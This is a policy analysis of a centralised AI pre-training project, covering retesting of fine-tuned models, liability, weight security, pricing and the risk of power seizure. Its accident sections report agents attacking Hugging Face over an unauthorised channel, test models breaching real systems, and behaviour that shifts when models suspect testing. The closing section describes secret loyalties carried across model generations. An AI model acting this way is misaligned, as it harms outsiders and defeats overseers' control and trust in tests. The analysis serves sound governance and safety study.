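Testers can account for later changes to a model by making some of them first. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of such a model should ideally cover "the range of ways that downstream actors can modify the model".

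In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and to comply with harmful requests. They had in mind a skilled developer with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing who could not train such a model from scratch. They compared the results with o3, an OpenAI model with unreleased weights that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger.

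The modified model was weaker than o3 overall. In biology, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either field, and the company released the weights. But the researchers found that a capable developer could remove almost all of the model's refusals without reducing its abilities.

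The project could test its own models in the same way, but it would have to assume that developers have much larger budgets. Suppose it spends $300 million on training a model, and a company may spend another third of that, $100 million, on further training. That would be ten to a hundred times the budget OpenAI assumed. The project would have to spend a similar amount to test the worst case directly, or accept that its estimate of the risk might be too low.

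OpenAI also thought the release would add little danger because, on most of the biology tests, another model with public weights already scored at or near the same level. The limited project could rarely make this argument, because it would have no Western rival and its newest model might be well ahead of anything already available to the public.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of pre-training, which leaves less for later training to bring back. Under the 2024 proposal, only the project could do this for a frontier model.

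O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents on biological topics that might help someone make a weapon. A keyword search let more than 90% of the documents through. The strictest filter removed all the rest, while a milder one used a small AI model to check some of them and put back those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

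The researchers tested the models with biology questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which the filtered models largely resisted. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened the safeguards of this kind tested in the study, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

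This is encouraging for the limited project because it suggests a safety decision made during pre-training can survive a fair amount of later training. But the models were very small, and Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from, has about 145 times as many weights. Each attempt to restore the knowledge took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a downstream company could do thousands of times as much training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. No combination of defences in the study withstood every attack.

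Partial filtering of training data may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without the same cut.

Filtering probably also works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers about pathogens, but hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which most customers want. Because every company would start from the same model, leaving out virology would also remove it for vaccine developers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers who keep their weights private could let trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge, though someone would have to decide which companies to trust.

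### Testing in two stages

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose that the developer of a base model and the firm that adapts it should each test their own part. The developer would test the model in a general setting with standard measures and publish the results. The adapting firm would test its version in the setting where people will use it. They would judge whether a change is substantial by both the amount of computation it took and a structured review of what could go wrong. They also want a database of models and their modifications, and simpler paperwork for small firms.

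The proposal for the limited project doesn't cover retesting, but it could work in much the same way. The project would test the base model for catastrophic risks, along with versions that its own staff had made as dangerous as they could. It would give the companies the results, the known weaknesses and a short set of repeatable tests for wider behaviour and safeguards. The companies would run these tests on every version with new weights, and the project would test the model again after some changes. The table shows how this might work, again with a 1% trigger for computation.

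| Change made by the company | What the company tests | Whether the project tests again |
|---|---|---|
| Connects the model to a hospital's records | Accuracy, privacy and the rules for medical software | No |
| Fine-tunes the model on scans | Accuracy, privacy and the short set | Only if results on the short set get clearly worse |
| Lets the model run code or use the internet unsupervised | The short set, with the new tools | Yes, before release |
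| Trains the model on pathogens or hacking, in any amount | The short set | Yes, before release |
| Adds more than 1% of the original training computation | The short set, at intervals | Yes, during training and before release |

As with computation, the project would have to measure changes from the model it originally handed over, not from the company's previous version.

Suppose six companies each release one new version a month, for a total of 72 a year, and a central test takes one team two weeks. Testing every version would take 144 weeks of work, enough to occupy about three teams all year. If only one version in six needed a central test, one team could finish the year's tests in 24 weeks.

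Waiting for tests might cost companies more than the tests. A company with a finished product would wait at least two weeks, and longer if others had applied first. Whenever the project released a new base model, all six companies would probably want tests at the same time. The project could also harm a company it disliked by delaying that company's tests, so a separate testing body might be fairer. Urgent repairs would need an exception, or customers would have to keep using a version with a known fault while its replacement waited to be tested.

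The US government's current plans are less ambitious. Outsiders can change models with openly available weights more freely than any others, but in August 2026 the government told AI companies that it would exempt these models from its planned voluntary safety tests, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

### Accidents during testing

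More testing also creates more opportunities for accidents. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI models, one an internal prototype, ran without the kind of safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time for a task that might be impossible.

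The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, but the staff decided not to stop the evaluation. The agents also got into systems used by a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and into a user's account at a third service.

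The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found six runs, the earliest in April, that had affected three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that helps it run such tests. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

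Anthropic's models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the newest model stopped when it realised this. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents, but they show that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. This makes it harder to predict from test results how the model will behave in ordinary use.

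A rule requiring developers to test a model before release would not have prevented any of this. As the legal research group LawAI points out, OpenAI's models harmed an outsider before the company had finished its internal testing. Anthropic now argues that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

It would be safer for the project, or a few licensed laboratories, to run the dangerous retests for every company. If six companies each tested their own models for hacking ability, they would need six secure environments and would probably hire several contractors to run them. Companies could still run tests that need no tools or network connection. However, fewer sites would mean longer queues, and a central laboratory can make mistakes too: OpenAI was running its own evaluation when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

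### One faulty product in Europe

Suppose a medical software firm fine-tunes the project's model to read scans and sells the tool to a hospital, where it misses tumours in 40 patients. The project's testers may have missed a weakness in the base model, the firm may have fine-tuned the model badly, or the hospital may have used the tool with a scanner that the firm had warned against.

Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the base model so that investigators can test it again. If the copy behaves properly under standard conditions, they think it is reasonable to blame the adaptation. This would work well for a tool that had started insulting patients. It would be less useful for the missed tumours, because the base model may never have been good at reading scans and would probably miss them too. Some faults also come from the base model and the adaptation together, as when a weakness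 in the base model causes no trouble until someone fine-tunes it on scans.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the project would have a provider's duties, and so would the medical firm if it changed the model enough. The project would have to give firms that build on its model the information they need. A hospital that only uses the finished tool would generally have fewer duties.

Following these rules would not settle who has to compensate the patients. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Patients would have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone had been careless. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the directive, and that this should happen at exactly the point where the AI Act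 makes the firm a provider. Small firms would have less paperwork, but their liability would not be reduced.

In their view, the original developer should generally not have to pay for risks that come only from how another firm applied its model. One exception is a developer that failed to give adequate instructions or warn about known limitations. The project would therefore have a legal reason to tell companies about every weakness it found. If a court held both the project and the firm liable, the patients could claim the full amount from either, and the two would then divide the cost.

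### Suing the project in the United States

American law is less settled. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), courts may hold an AI company strictly liable for harm its agents cause, or liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, and they can divide responsibility among several firms. The user may also be partly responsible. In an Australian case that Axios describes, a user asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The request was innocent, but the user had given the agent the freedom to act on it.

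A project owned by the US government would be harder to sue than a private company. People can sue the federal government only where it has agreed to be sued. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, it accepted liability for ordinary negligence by its employees, with many exceptions, including one for decisions that call for judgement about policy. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court relied on this exception to reject claims over the Texas City disaster, in which fertiliser made under a government programme exploded and killed more than 500 people. The project could argue that approving a model despite a known risk was also a policy decision. The court also ruled in *Dalehite* that the Act does not allow claims based on strict liability.

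A private contractor running the project might have a defence too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker had warned the government of any dangers that only the maker knew about. Courts disagree about whether this protection extends beyond military equipment. An AI contractor might also struggle to show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, since nobody can specify in advance what each of a model's weights should be.

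The patients might then be able to recover money only from the medical software firm, which had no part in pre-training and could not have corrected it. Large companies could insure themselves and raise their prices, but small ones might stay out of the market. Congress could avoid this by letting people sue the project under the law that sets it up, or by creating a compensation fund like the one it created for vaccine injuries in 1986, which is funded by a tax on each dose. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, but the bill would do little for these patients if the project kept its immunity.

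Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the threat of lawsuits may also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A tester's frank report could become evidence against their employer. A project immune from liability would have less reason to hide such findings, but also less reason to act on them. Ramakrishnan wants the government or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing risks properly. For the limited project, these reviewers would have to be independent of its leaders.

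### State laws on frontier developers

State governments have focused on making developers disclose risks. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam (2026), in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

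None of the four states wrote its law for an industry in which one body pre-trains the model and another sells it. A downstream company might count as a frontier developer only if the law added the project's training compute to the company's own. A federal project might be exempt, since states generally can't regulate the federal government. The companies might then have to report incidents and pay for audits even though the body that built the model would not.

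Congress could also overrule the states. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill still pending in late November 2026, would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). However, according to a summary from one of its sponsors, the bill would let more protective state laws stand. Tam notes that other bills in Congress would require independent audits and tests before release, but none has become law.

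### When each party blames another

Even two firms working together can give different accounts of a failure. On 5 August 2026, Meta said that one of its Muse Spark models had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems during a test. Meta attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", a contractor that Anthropic had also used (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular replied that this was the same test-environment problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

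Anthropic had called that problem a misunderstanding between the two firms, and acknowledged that either could have made the breaches less likely by reviewing the test records more thoroughly. It also said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". By Irregular's account, Meta blamed its contractor for the same kind of fault that Anthropic took on itself. An affected company could not have worked out from the public statements whom to sue.

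The limited project would involve more parties, and each would have a plausible excuse if the model caused harm. The project could say a company's fine-tuning had made the project's tests irrelevant, and the company could say the project had supplied a flawed model. The company might also blame the contractor that retested its version, or a hospital that used it.

Contracts and legislation could settle much of this in advance. The company that sells a product could compensate the customer first, then recover the money from the project if the fault was in the base model. That would require the project to keep a copy of every model it handed over, along with the test results and warnings it gave. For accidents during testing, the simplest rule would be that whoever ordered the test pays for any damage to outsiders, even if a contractor set it up wrongly. Hugging Face, for example, had no say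 in how OpenAI ran its evaluation, and should not have to work out which of several firms made the mistake.

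## What access companies would get, and at what price

The 2024 proposal requires the project to share near-frontier models. This access is worth little to a company if the model arrives too late or costs too much to build a business on. Its value also depends on whether the company can keep the model after a dispute with its only supplier.

### Three forms of access

The project could give each company the weights, or keep them and let companies fine-tune the model on the project's computers. It could also let companies run the weights in sealed hardware, which is built so that even the machine's owner can't read them.

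A medical software firm that received the weights could change the model in any way, for example by shrinking it to run on cheaper chips, and could keep patients' records in its own building. But the project could still refuse to supply the next model, so a firm that expected to need one might hesitate to criticise the project.

If the firm fine-tuned on the project's computers, it would depend on the project's training tools, and the project could read its training examples and cut off its access within minutes. The project would also host the model, which amounts to selling API access wholesale. Under the 2024 comment, the project may not sell API access, so either the ban would need an exception or another body would have to run the computers.

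Some companies would not want their supplier to see so much. In June 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater published tests on six document-analysis tasks that its investment staff consider trivial. The best available models scored around 50%, and under 80% even with instructions written by Bridgewater's experts. Bridgewater then trained a Chinese model with public weights on examples its experts had labelled, and reached 84.7% at about a fourteenth of the running cost. The improvement came from the labelled examples, which Bridgewater preferred to use to train a model it owned.

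A contract can forbid the supplier to learn from customers' data. The largest American providers now promise business customers that they will not train on their content by default. But OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had sent through its API, and did not adopt this default until March 2023. The limited project would have no products of its own to improve with a customer's secrets, but it would still need good training data.

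Sealed hardware, which engineers call confidential computing, is a compromise that would let a downstream company use the model without being able to copy it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the chip proves which program it is running, encrypts the data in its memory, and lets information in and out only through narrow channels. The company could start an approved program on a sealed machine, which would send proof of this to whoever holds the decryption key. The key holder would then unlock the weights for that program alone.

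The company could change only what the approved programs allowed. Fine-tuning could also take place inside the sealed machine, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends protecting it as strongly as ordinary use. But a company's own training program could copy the weights out of the machine, so somebody would have to inspect each program first. The programs would also determine what the project could see. They might report only the number of tokens, which would be enough for billing.

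Whoever held the keys could cut a company off by refusing to unlock the weights the next time its machines restarted. The proposers don't discuss sealed hardware, but with it they could take this power away from the project by giving the keys to an independent trustee. The trustee would release them to every company that met published conditions.

The hardware slows the model down somewhat. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that two small models produced 17.7% and 21.1% fewer tokens on a sealed chip, so a company would need about 22% to 27% more chips to serve the same customers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a smaller slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell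 GPUs* (2026) found that tuning the software removed most of the slowdown. All these figures are for running models, and training might be different.

A more serious weakness is that somebody has to guard the machines. The *Crypto x AI* survey says that users of sealed hardware must still trust the cloud provider to prevent physical attacks. A downstream company that kept the machine on its own premises would have plenty of time to attack it. The machines would be safer in a guarded data centre that belonged to neither the company nor the project.

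| | Company holds the weights | Fine-tuning on the project's computers | Sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can change | Anything | Whatever the project's tools allow | Whatever the approved programs allow |
| What the project can see | Only what the company reports | Training examples, requests and answers | Possibly only the amount of use |
| What a supplier can cut off | Future models | The current model, at once | The current model, by withholding the key |
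| Where a thief could find the weights | At every company | At the project | At every site, but protected by the hardware |

### How secure the weights would be

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about protecting the weights of frontier models and defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
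| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND includes confidential computing among the measures for SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 they considered the technology too immature for everyday use. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, which would require completely isolated networks and eight independent layers of security. Some of the necessary changes might take years.

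Frontier developers are still well short of that. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts them at about SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, guessed that most were just finishing SL2. These are outsiders' estimates, since companies don't publish their levels. But *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also says that current best practice falls short of SL5. If the richest AI companies can stop criminals but not states, a firm that makes radiology tools would probably be less secure.

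Every copy of the weights also has to be secure, because stealing one is enough. RAND treats a model run on another organisation's premises as a separate environment to protect, and warns that extra, less secure copies can defeat otherwise excellent security. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. If six companies each gave 20 people access, that would be 120 people, not counting the project's own staff.

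RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer, and a project that shared its weights would risk the same kind of leak.

In the discussion beneath Davidson and Hadshar's note, Scher used invented figures to show how the risk of theft grows with the number of targets. Hackers with a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project might have only a 33% chance against each of three, because they would have to divide their efforts. But their chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

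Scher compared numbers of developers, but the same calculation applies to downstream companies. If six companies hold the weights and each has a 10% chance of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. To bring that combined risk down to 10%, each company would have to reduce its own risk to about 1.7%. These figures are also invented, and the combined risk would be lower if all six companies shared the same weaknesses.

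Every company would hold the same model, unlike independent developers, who would each have their own. Hackers could therefore put all their effort into the company with the weakest security. This suggests that the project should set one security standard for all companies and check that they meet it, even if that excluded some small firms.

In reply to a related objection, Hadshar argued that several projects need not be as secure as one, as long as they are secure enough for the danger involved. She expected that the US government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, for two to five projects. If six companies held the weights as well as the limited project, there would be seven sites to protect, more than her estimate covers. Her estimate therefore gives little support to giving companies the weights, though it might support sealed hardware in two or three shared data centres.

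Theft would do less damage if the companies had only an older model. Only the project would hold the newest weights, so a thief who robbed a company would get a model the project had already surpassed. People who worry mostly about theft therefore have a reason to want a long delay before the project shares a model, while people who worry about the project's power want a short one.

People can use a model without authorisation even if its developer never shares the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which a group of outsiders used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. But a developer can cut off this kind of access by closing the misused account, which it can't do once the weights are stolen.

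The project would also want to protect its methods. RAND notes that someone with the weights might be able to work out the model's design from them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that know-how is harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of it away. If engineers at six companies worked closely with the project's staff, they would learn a lot about how to build a frontier model. That would help them adapt the current model, but also help anyone who later wanted to train a rival illegally or abroad.

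### How far behind the companies would be

Neither founding text defines "near-frontier", but the 10-fold gap in effective compute that Davidson and Hadshar suggest for a leading developer's sales to its rivals gives a rough idea of the delay. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the delay in months is:

12 × log 10 ÷ log *g*

The right value for *g* is uncertain. If raw computation kept growing at the 4.1-fold a year that Korinek and Vipra report, and algorithms became about 3.7 times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow roughly 15-fold a year and the delay would be about 10 months. If algorithms instead became about 7.4 times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow about 30-fold a year and the delay would be about 8 months. Both rates of algorithmic progress are assumptions. With no algorithmic progress, the companies would wait almost 20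 months.

The real delay would usually be longer, because developers release models at intervals. Suppose the project finishes a new model every six months and effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Each model would then have about 3.9 times as much effective compute as the one before. In July, the project's best model would be only 3.9 times ahead of January's, so it would not have to share January's model until the following January. At 30-fold growth, each model would have 5.5 times as much effective compute as the one before, and the companies would still wait 12 months. By the time they got the next model, the one they were selling would be 18 months old.

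The project could also lengthen the delay without breaking the rule. If the rule counted only pre-training, and the project spent a year improving its best model through reinforcement learning or better scaffolding, it would not have to give the companies anything new. They could do their own reinforcement learning on the old base model, but the gap between their models and the project's could still grow.

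The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which uses open models heavily, estimated in mid-2026 that the leading developers were three to six months ahead of the best models with public weights. This is only one company's estimate, and it concerns practical usefulness rather than effective compute. Even so, a delay of 8 to 12 months looks long by comparison. A company might prefer a free Chinese model to an older one that it had to buy from the project.

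That alternative might not last. The lag is short today partly because many developers compete and some publish their weights. With a single Western project, companies' only alternative would be foreign open models, which governments might ban for security reasons. Those models might also fall further behind the project's.

How much the delay matters depends on what a company sells. Bridgewater's result suggests that a firm with good data of its own can do very well on narrow tasks with an older model, so a maker of radiology tools might hardly notice the delay. A company selling a general assistant or a coding agent would suffer more, particularly if foreign competitors had newer models.

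The public would have more reason to worry about what the project did with its best model in the meantime. The project could use it to build the next model faster, which Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop". One of their remedies is to give outsiders swift access to the leader's most capable tools. Downstream companies and other outsiders could use faster access to check the project's work and defend themselves against misuse, though the companies could not use it to catch up in pre-training.

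A deadline would be simpler to enforce than a ratio. For example, the law could require the project to share every model within six months of finishing it, unless the model had failed its safety tests. But if research agents made effective compute grow 1,000-fold a year, a six-month delay would leave the companies behind by a factor of about 32. The 10-fold rule would cut the delay to four months. A law could use both limits and apply whichever came first. It could also define "finished" so that the project couldn't avoid the deadline by calling its models unfinished.

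### What the project could charge

According to the 2024 comment, the limited project "can't charge monopoly prices". But it could charge the companies monopoly prices, and they would pass the cost on to the public.

A simple model shows how. Suppose that at a price *P* people buy *Q* units of AI service, where *P* = 100 − *Q*, and that each unit costs 20 to supply. The companies have no other costs and compete so hard that they resell at the wholesale price, *w*. The project's profit, before the cost of training, is:

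(*w* − 20) × (100 − *w*)

This is highest when *w* is 60. Users then pay 60 and buy 40 units, the same as if the project were a monopolist selling to them directly. Adding more companies would not lower the price, because competition between them can remove only their own profit.

A regulator could make the project charge only the cost of supply, which is 20 per unit. Users would buy twice as much, but the project would have nothing left to pay for training. If training costs 1,200, the lowest single price that recovers it is 40, since the project would then sell 60 units and earn 20 on each after the cost of supply. In the table, the benefit to users is the value they get from the service beyond what they pay for it.

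| Wholesale price | Units sold | Project's income above running costs | Left after training costs | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no regulation) | 40 | 1,600 | 400 | 800 |
| 40 (recovers training costs) | 60 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 20 (cost of supply) | 80 | 0 | −1,200 | 3,200 |

If taxpayers covered the 1,200, a price of 20 would give the largest total benefit, 2,000 (3,200 − 1,200), compared with 1,800 at a price of 40. But the government would have to raise the money, and politicians could control a project more easily if it depended on an annual budget.

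The project could instead charge a fixed fee. If six companies each paid 200 for access and then 20 per unit, the fixed fees would also raise 1,200. As with the cost of entering the market, companies could earn the fee back only if their products were different enough for users to pay extra. A fixed fee would also favour large companies over small ones.

If the companies did not compete hard, separating them from the project could make users pay even more than they would to a monopolist, because the companies would add a second markup. If only one company resold the model and paid a wholesale price of 60, it would maximise its profit by charging 80, and users would buy just 20 units. With six companies that each decided how much to sell, a standard model of competition gives a price of about 66.

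Korinek and Vipra list a single markup among the benefits of vertical integration, in which one firm owns successive stages of production. An integrated firm can also control quality more easily, and it avoids some of the disputes that arise when firms have invested in equipment or skills useful only with a particular partner. For example, a medical firm that had spent two years building its tool around the project's model would be in a weak bargaining position if the project then raised its price. But Korinek and Vipra also warn that an integrated firm can deny its rivals something they need, and that having fewer independent firms may reduce innovation. The limited project gives up the benefits of integration to avoid these dangers, which is reasonable if somebody also controls the wholesale price.

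The lack of a rival would matter more as costs fell. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 18 months, while competition was fierce. In the simple model, if the cost of supply fell from 20 to 10, competing suppliers would cut their price by the full 10, while an unregulated project would cut its price by only 5, from 60 to 55.

The form of access would limit how the project could charge. It could charge per token if the model ran on its own computers or on sealed hardware that counted tokens. A company holding the weights would pay for its own computing, and the project could not easily check how much that company used the model. The project would probably have to sell a licence for a fixed sum, which again favours large companies. Korinek and Vipra point out that one firm's use of a trained model does not use it up, so the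 ideal price for a copy is zero. That is an argument for public funding, though they accept that free distribution would stop being feasible if models became dangerous enough.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest "cheap API access" as a duty for a leading developer, but they don't say how cheap. A duty to sell with no limit on the price would achieve little, since the project could ask for more than anybody would pay. To set a limit, a regulator would have to decide which costs to count, as regulators of telephone networks have had to do. The project would use the same chips to train models, test them, run research agents and perhaps serve the companies, so it would have a strong incentive to attribute as much of the cost as possible to serving the companies.

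The delay would also reduce what companies were willing to pay. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who has announced that he is joining OpenAI, argues that developers recover their training costs in the few months after a release, before cheaper models catch up. If he is right, a project that shared its models 10 months late might be unable to recover its costs at any price.

### Who could be cut off, and from what

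A supplier can favour some customers without charging them less. Korinek and Vipra give the example of OpenAI, which let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. Like Narechania and Sitaraman, they see a case for a duty to treat customers equally, at least if models become as essential as electricity. American utility law requires similar prices for similar customers who receive similar services, but for AI the duty would also have to cover when customers get access.

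Windsurf, a start-up, sold a coding assistant built on Claude. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access altogether while OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also promoting its own coding product, Claude Code, to the same customers.

The limited project would have no commercial motive to cut off a company, since it would have neither a coding product nor a Western rival. This is one of the proposal's clearest advantages over the present market. But when Windsurf lost access, it could look for another supplier. A company cut off by the project, perhaps for exposing a fault or because officials disliked its owner, would have no other Western source of frontier models. It would need a right to continued supply during any dispute and a quick appeal to someone outside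 the project.

The government can cut off access too. In June 2026, an American export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline for every customer worldwide for 18 days. Weights on a company's own machines would have kept working, though using them might have been illegal. A centralised project would make such orders easier to carry out, because officials would have only one supplier to instruct.

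Developers have also begun to sell different capabilities to different customers. Fable 5's filters blocked a wide range of cybersecurity work, including tasks that honest security firms do every day, and passed the blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the version with full capabilities, only to American institutions on a government-approved list. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to selected partners and gave the government their names at its request.

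The 2024 proposal does not specify whether a restricted version would satisfy the duty to share. If it would, the project could give every company a model that could not do the most valuable work and keep the full version for itself and the government. Otherwise, the project would have to give companies dangerous capabilities that today's developers withhold. A firm that makes holiday planners does not need these capabilities, but a security firm needs some of them to find flaws in software.

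The project could restrict access more tightly for more dangerous models. Companies might receive the weights of older models, run newer ones in sealed hardware, and use the most dangerous capabilities only on the project's computers, where staff could watch for misuse. This would give most companies considerable freedom while keeping the riskiest weights in one place. Someone would still have to decide which companies could use the strongest models, and excluded companies would have to compete against those with access.

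## Whether the project could be kept to its two tasks

Even if the project shared its models on time, at a fair price, with every company that qualified, it would still have its best model to itself for several months, and outsiders would see little of what it did with that model. The 2024 proposal would ban the project from selling, advertising and lobbying, but most of its remaining power would come from what its staff did in private.

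### The power of a project that sells nothing

The project would be the first to use every new model. A director who wanted a bigger budget could ask the model which members of Congress to approach and what each of them would find persuasive. The director might then make a few phone calls, which cost nothing and look like ordinary contact with politicians. A model that was good at hacking could also get the private messages of the project's critics. Both uses would break the rules, but an inspector could probably discover them only from a record of what people had asked the model to do.

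An ordinary developer has to divide its chips between its own work and serving customers. If the downstream companies ran the limited project's models on their own machines, the project could use all its chips for training, testing and research agents.

These agents could matter more than anything the project gave up. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People still review that code, and writing code is only part of AI research, but tests suggest that models can also do more research work without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, models succeeded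 about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the test's ceiling 15 months later.

Anthropic could have Claude write its code even if it sold nothing. A pre-training project could use its own agents the same way without breaking any ban, and its lead over the companies could grow as the agents improved.

The project's choice of training data would also influence what the companies' customers read, because it would affect every product built on the model. If the data left out most criticism of the project, for example, assistants from all six companies might describe it too favourably, and customers might not notice the bias by comparing them.

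### Three routes to a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. Even coups that succeeded with just a few battalions, because other forces did not intervene, needed people. AI could do these people's work. The scenarios assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking, which was well beyond the models of April 2025.

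One route is to replace people with AI systems that openly obey a single leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders. If the robots were also trained to obey the law, but their training did not specify which took priority, they might carry out an illegal order. The limited project could not sell software to the army, so a president would have to get these robots through the downstream companies. Having several companies would help if most refused, but the president would need only one to agree. Inside the project, research agents could replace most of the staff, and the 2024 proposal does nothing to prevent that.

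A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable models. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government centralises AI development and lets only a small group of officials, including the President, use the most advanced hacking capabilities. When the legislature opposes him, the President hacks into the army's robots, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law. Even if the army had no robots, a small group might use AI to design and build weapons in secret.

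The duty to share near-frontier models would reduce this danger, but the companies would get an older model, possibly without its most dangerous capabilities. Auditors and legislators, who would check the project, might get no access, since the proposers do not mention it. Forethought recommends different rules for different capabilities. It says several government bodies should oversee military research, and hacking capabilities should go first to people who secure critical systems. It also recommends that employees and auditors share access to AI research capabilities, and that strategic capabilities usually go to the public, or at least to auditors and all political parties. The limited project would need rules like these for both its newest model and the one it shares.

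The remaining route is a secret loyalty. Forethought considers an executive at a leading developer the person most likely to plant one. An executive whose research agents obeyed every order could tell them to plant a loyalty in the next generation of models, which would then plant it in the one after. By the time an army tested the models it was buying, the loyalty might be several generations old, and earlier models might have done a lot to help the new ones pass the tests.

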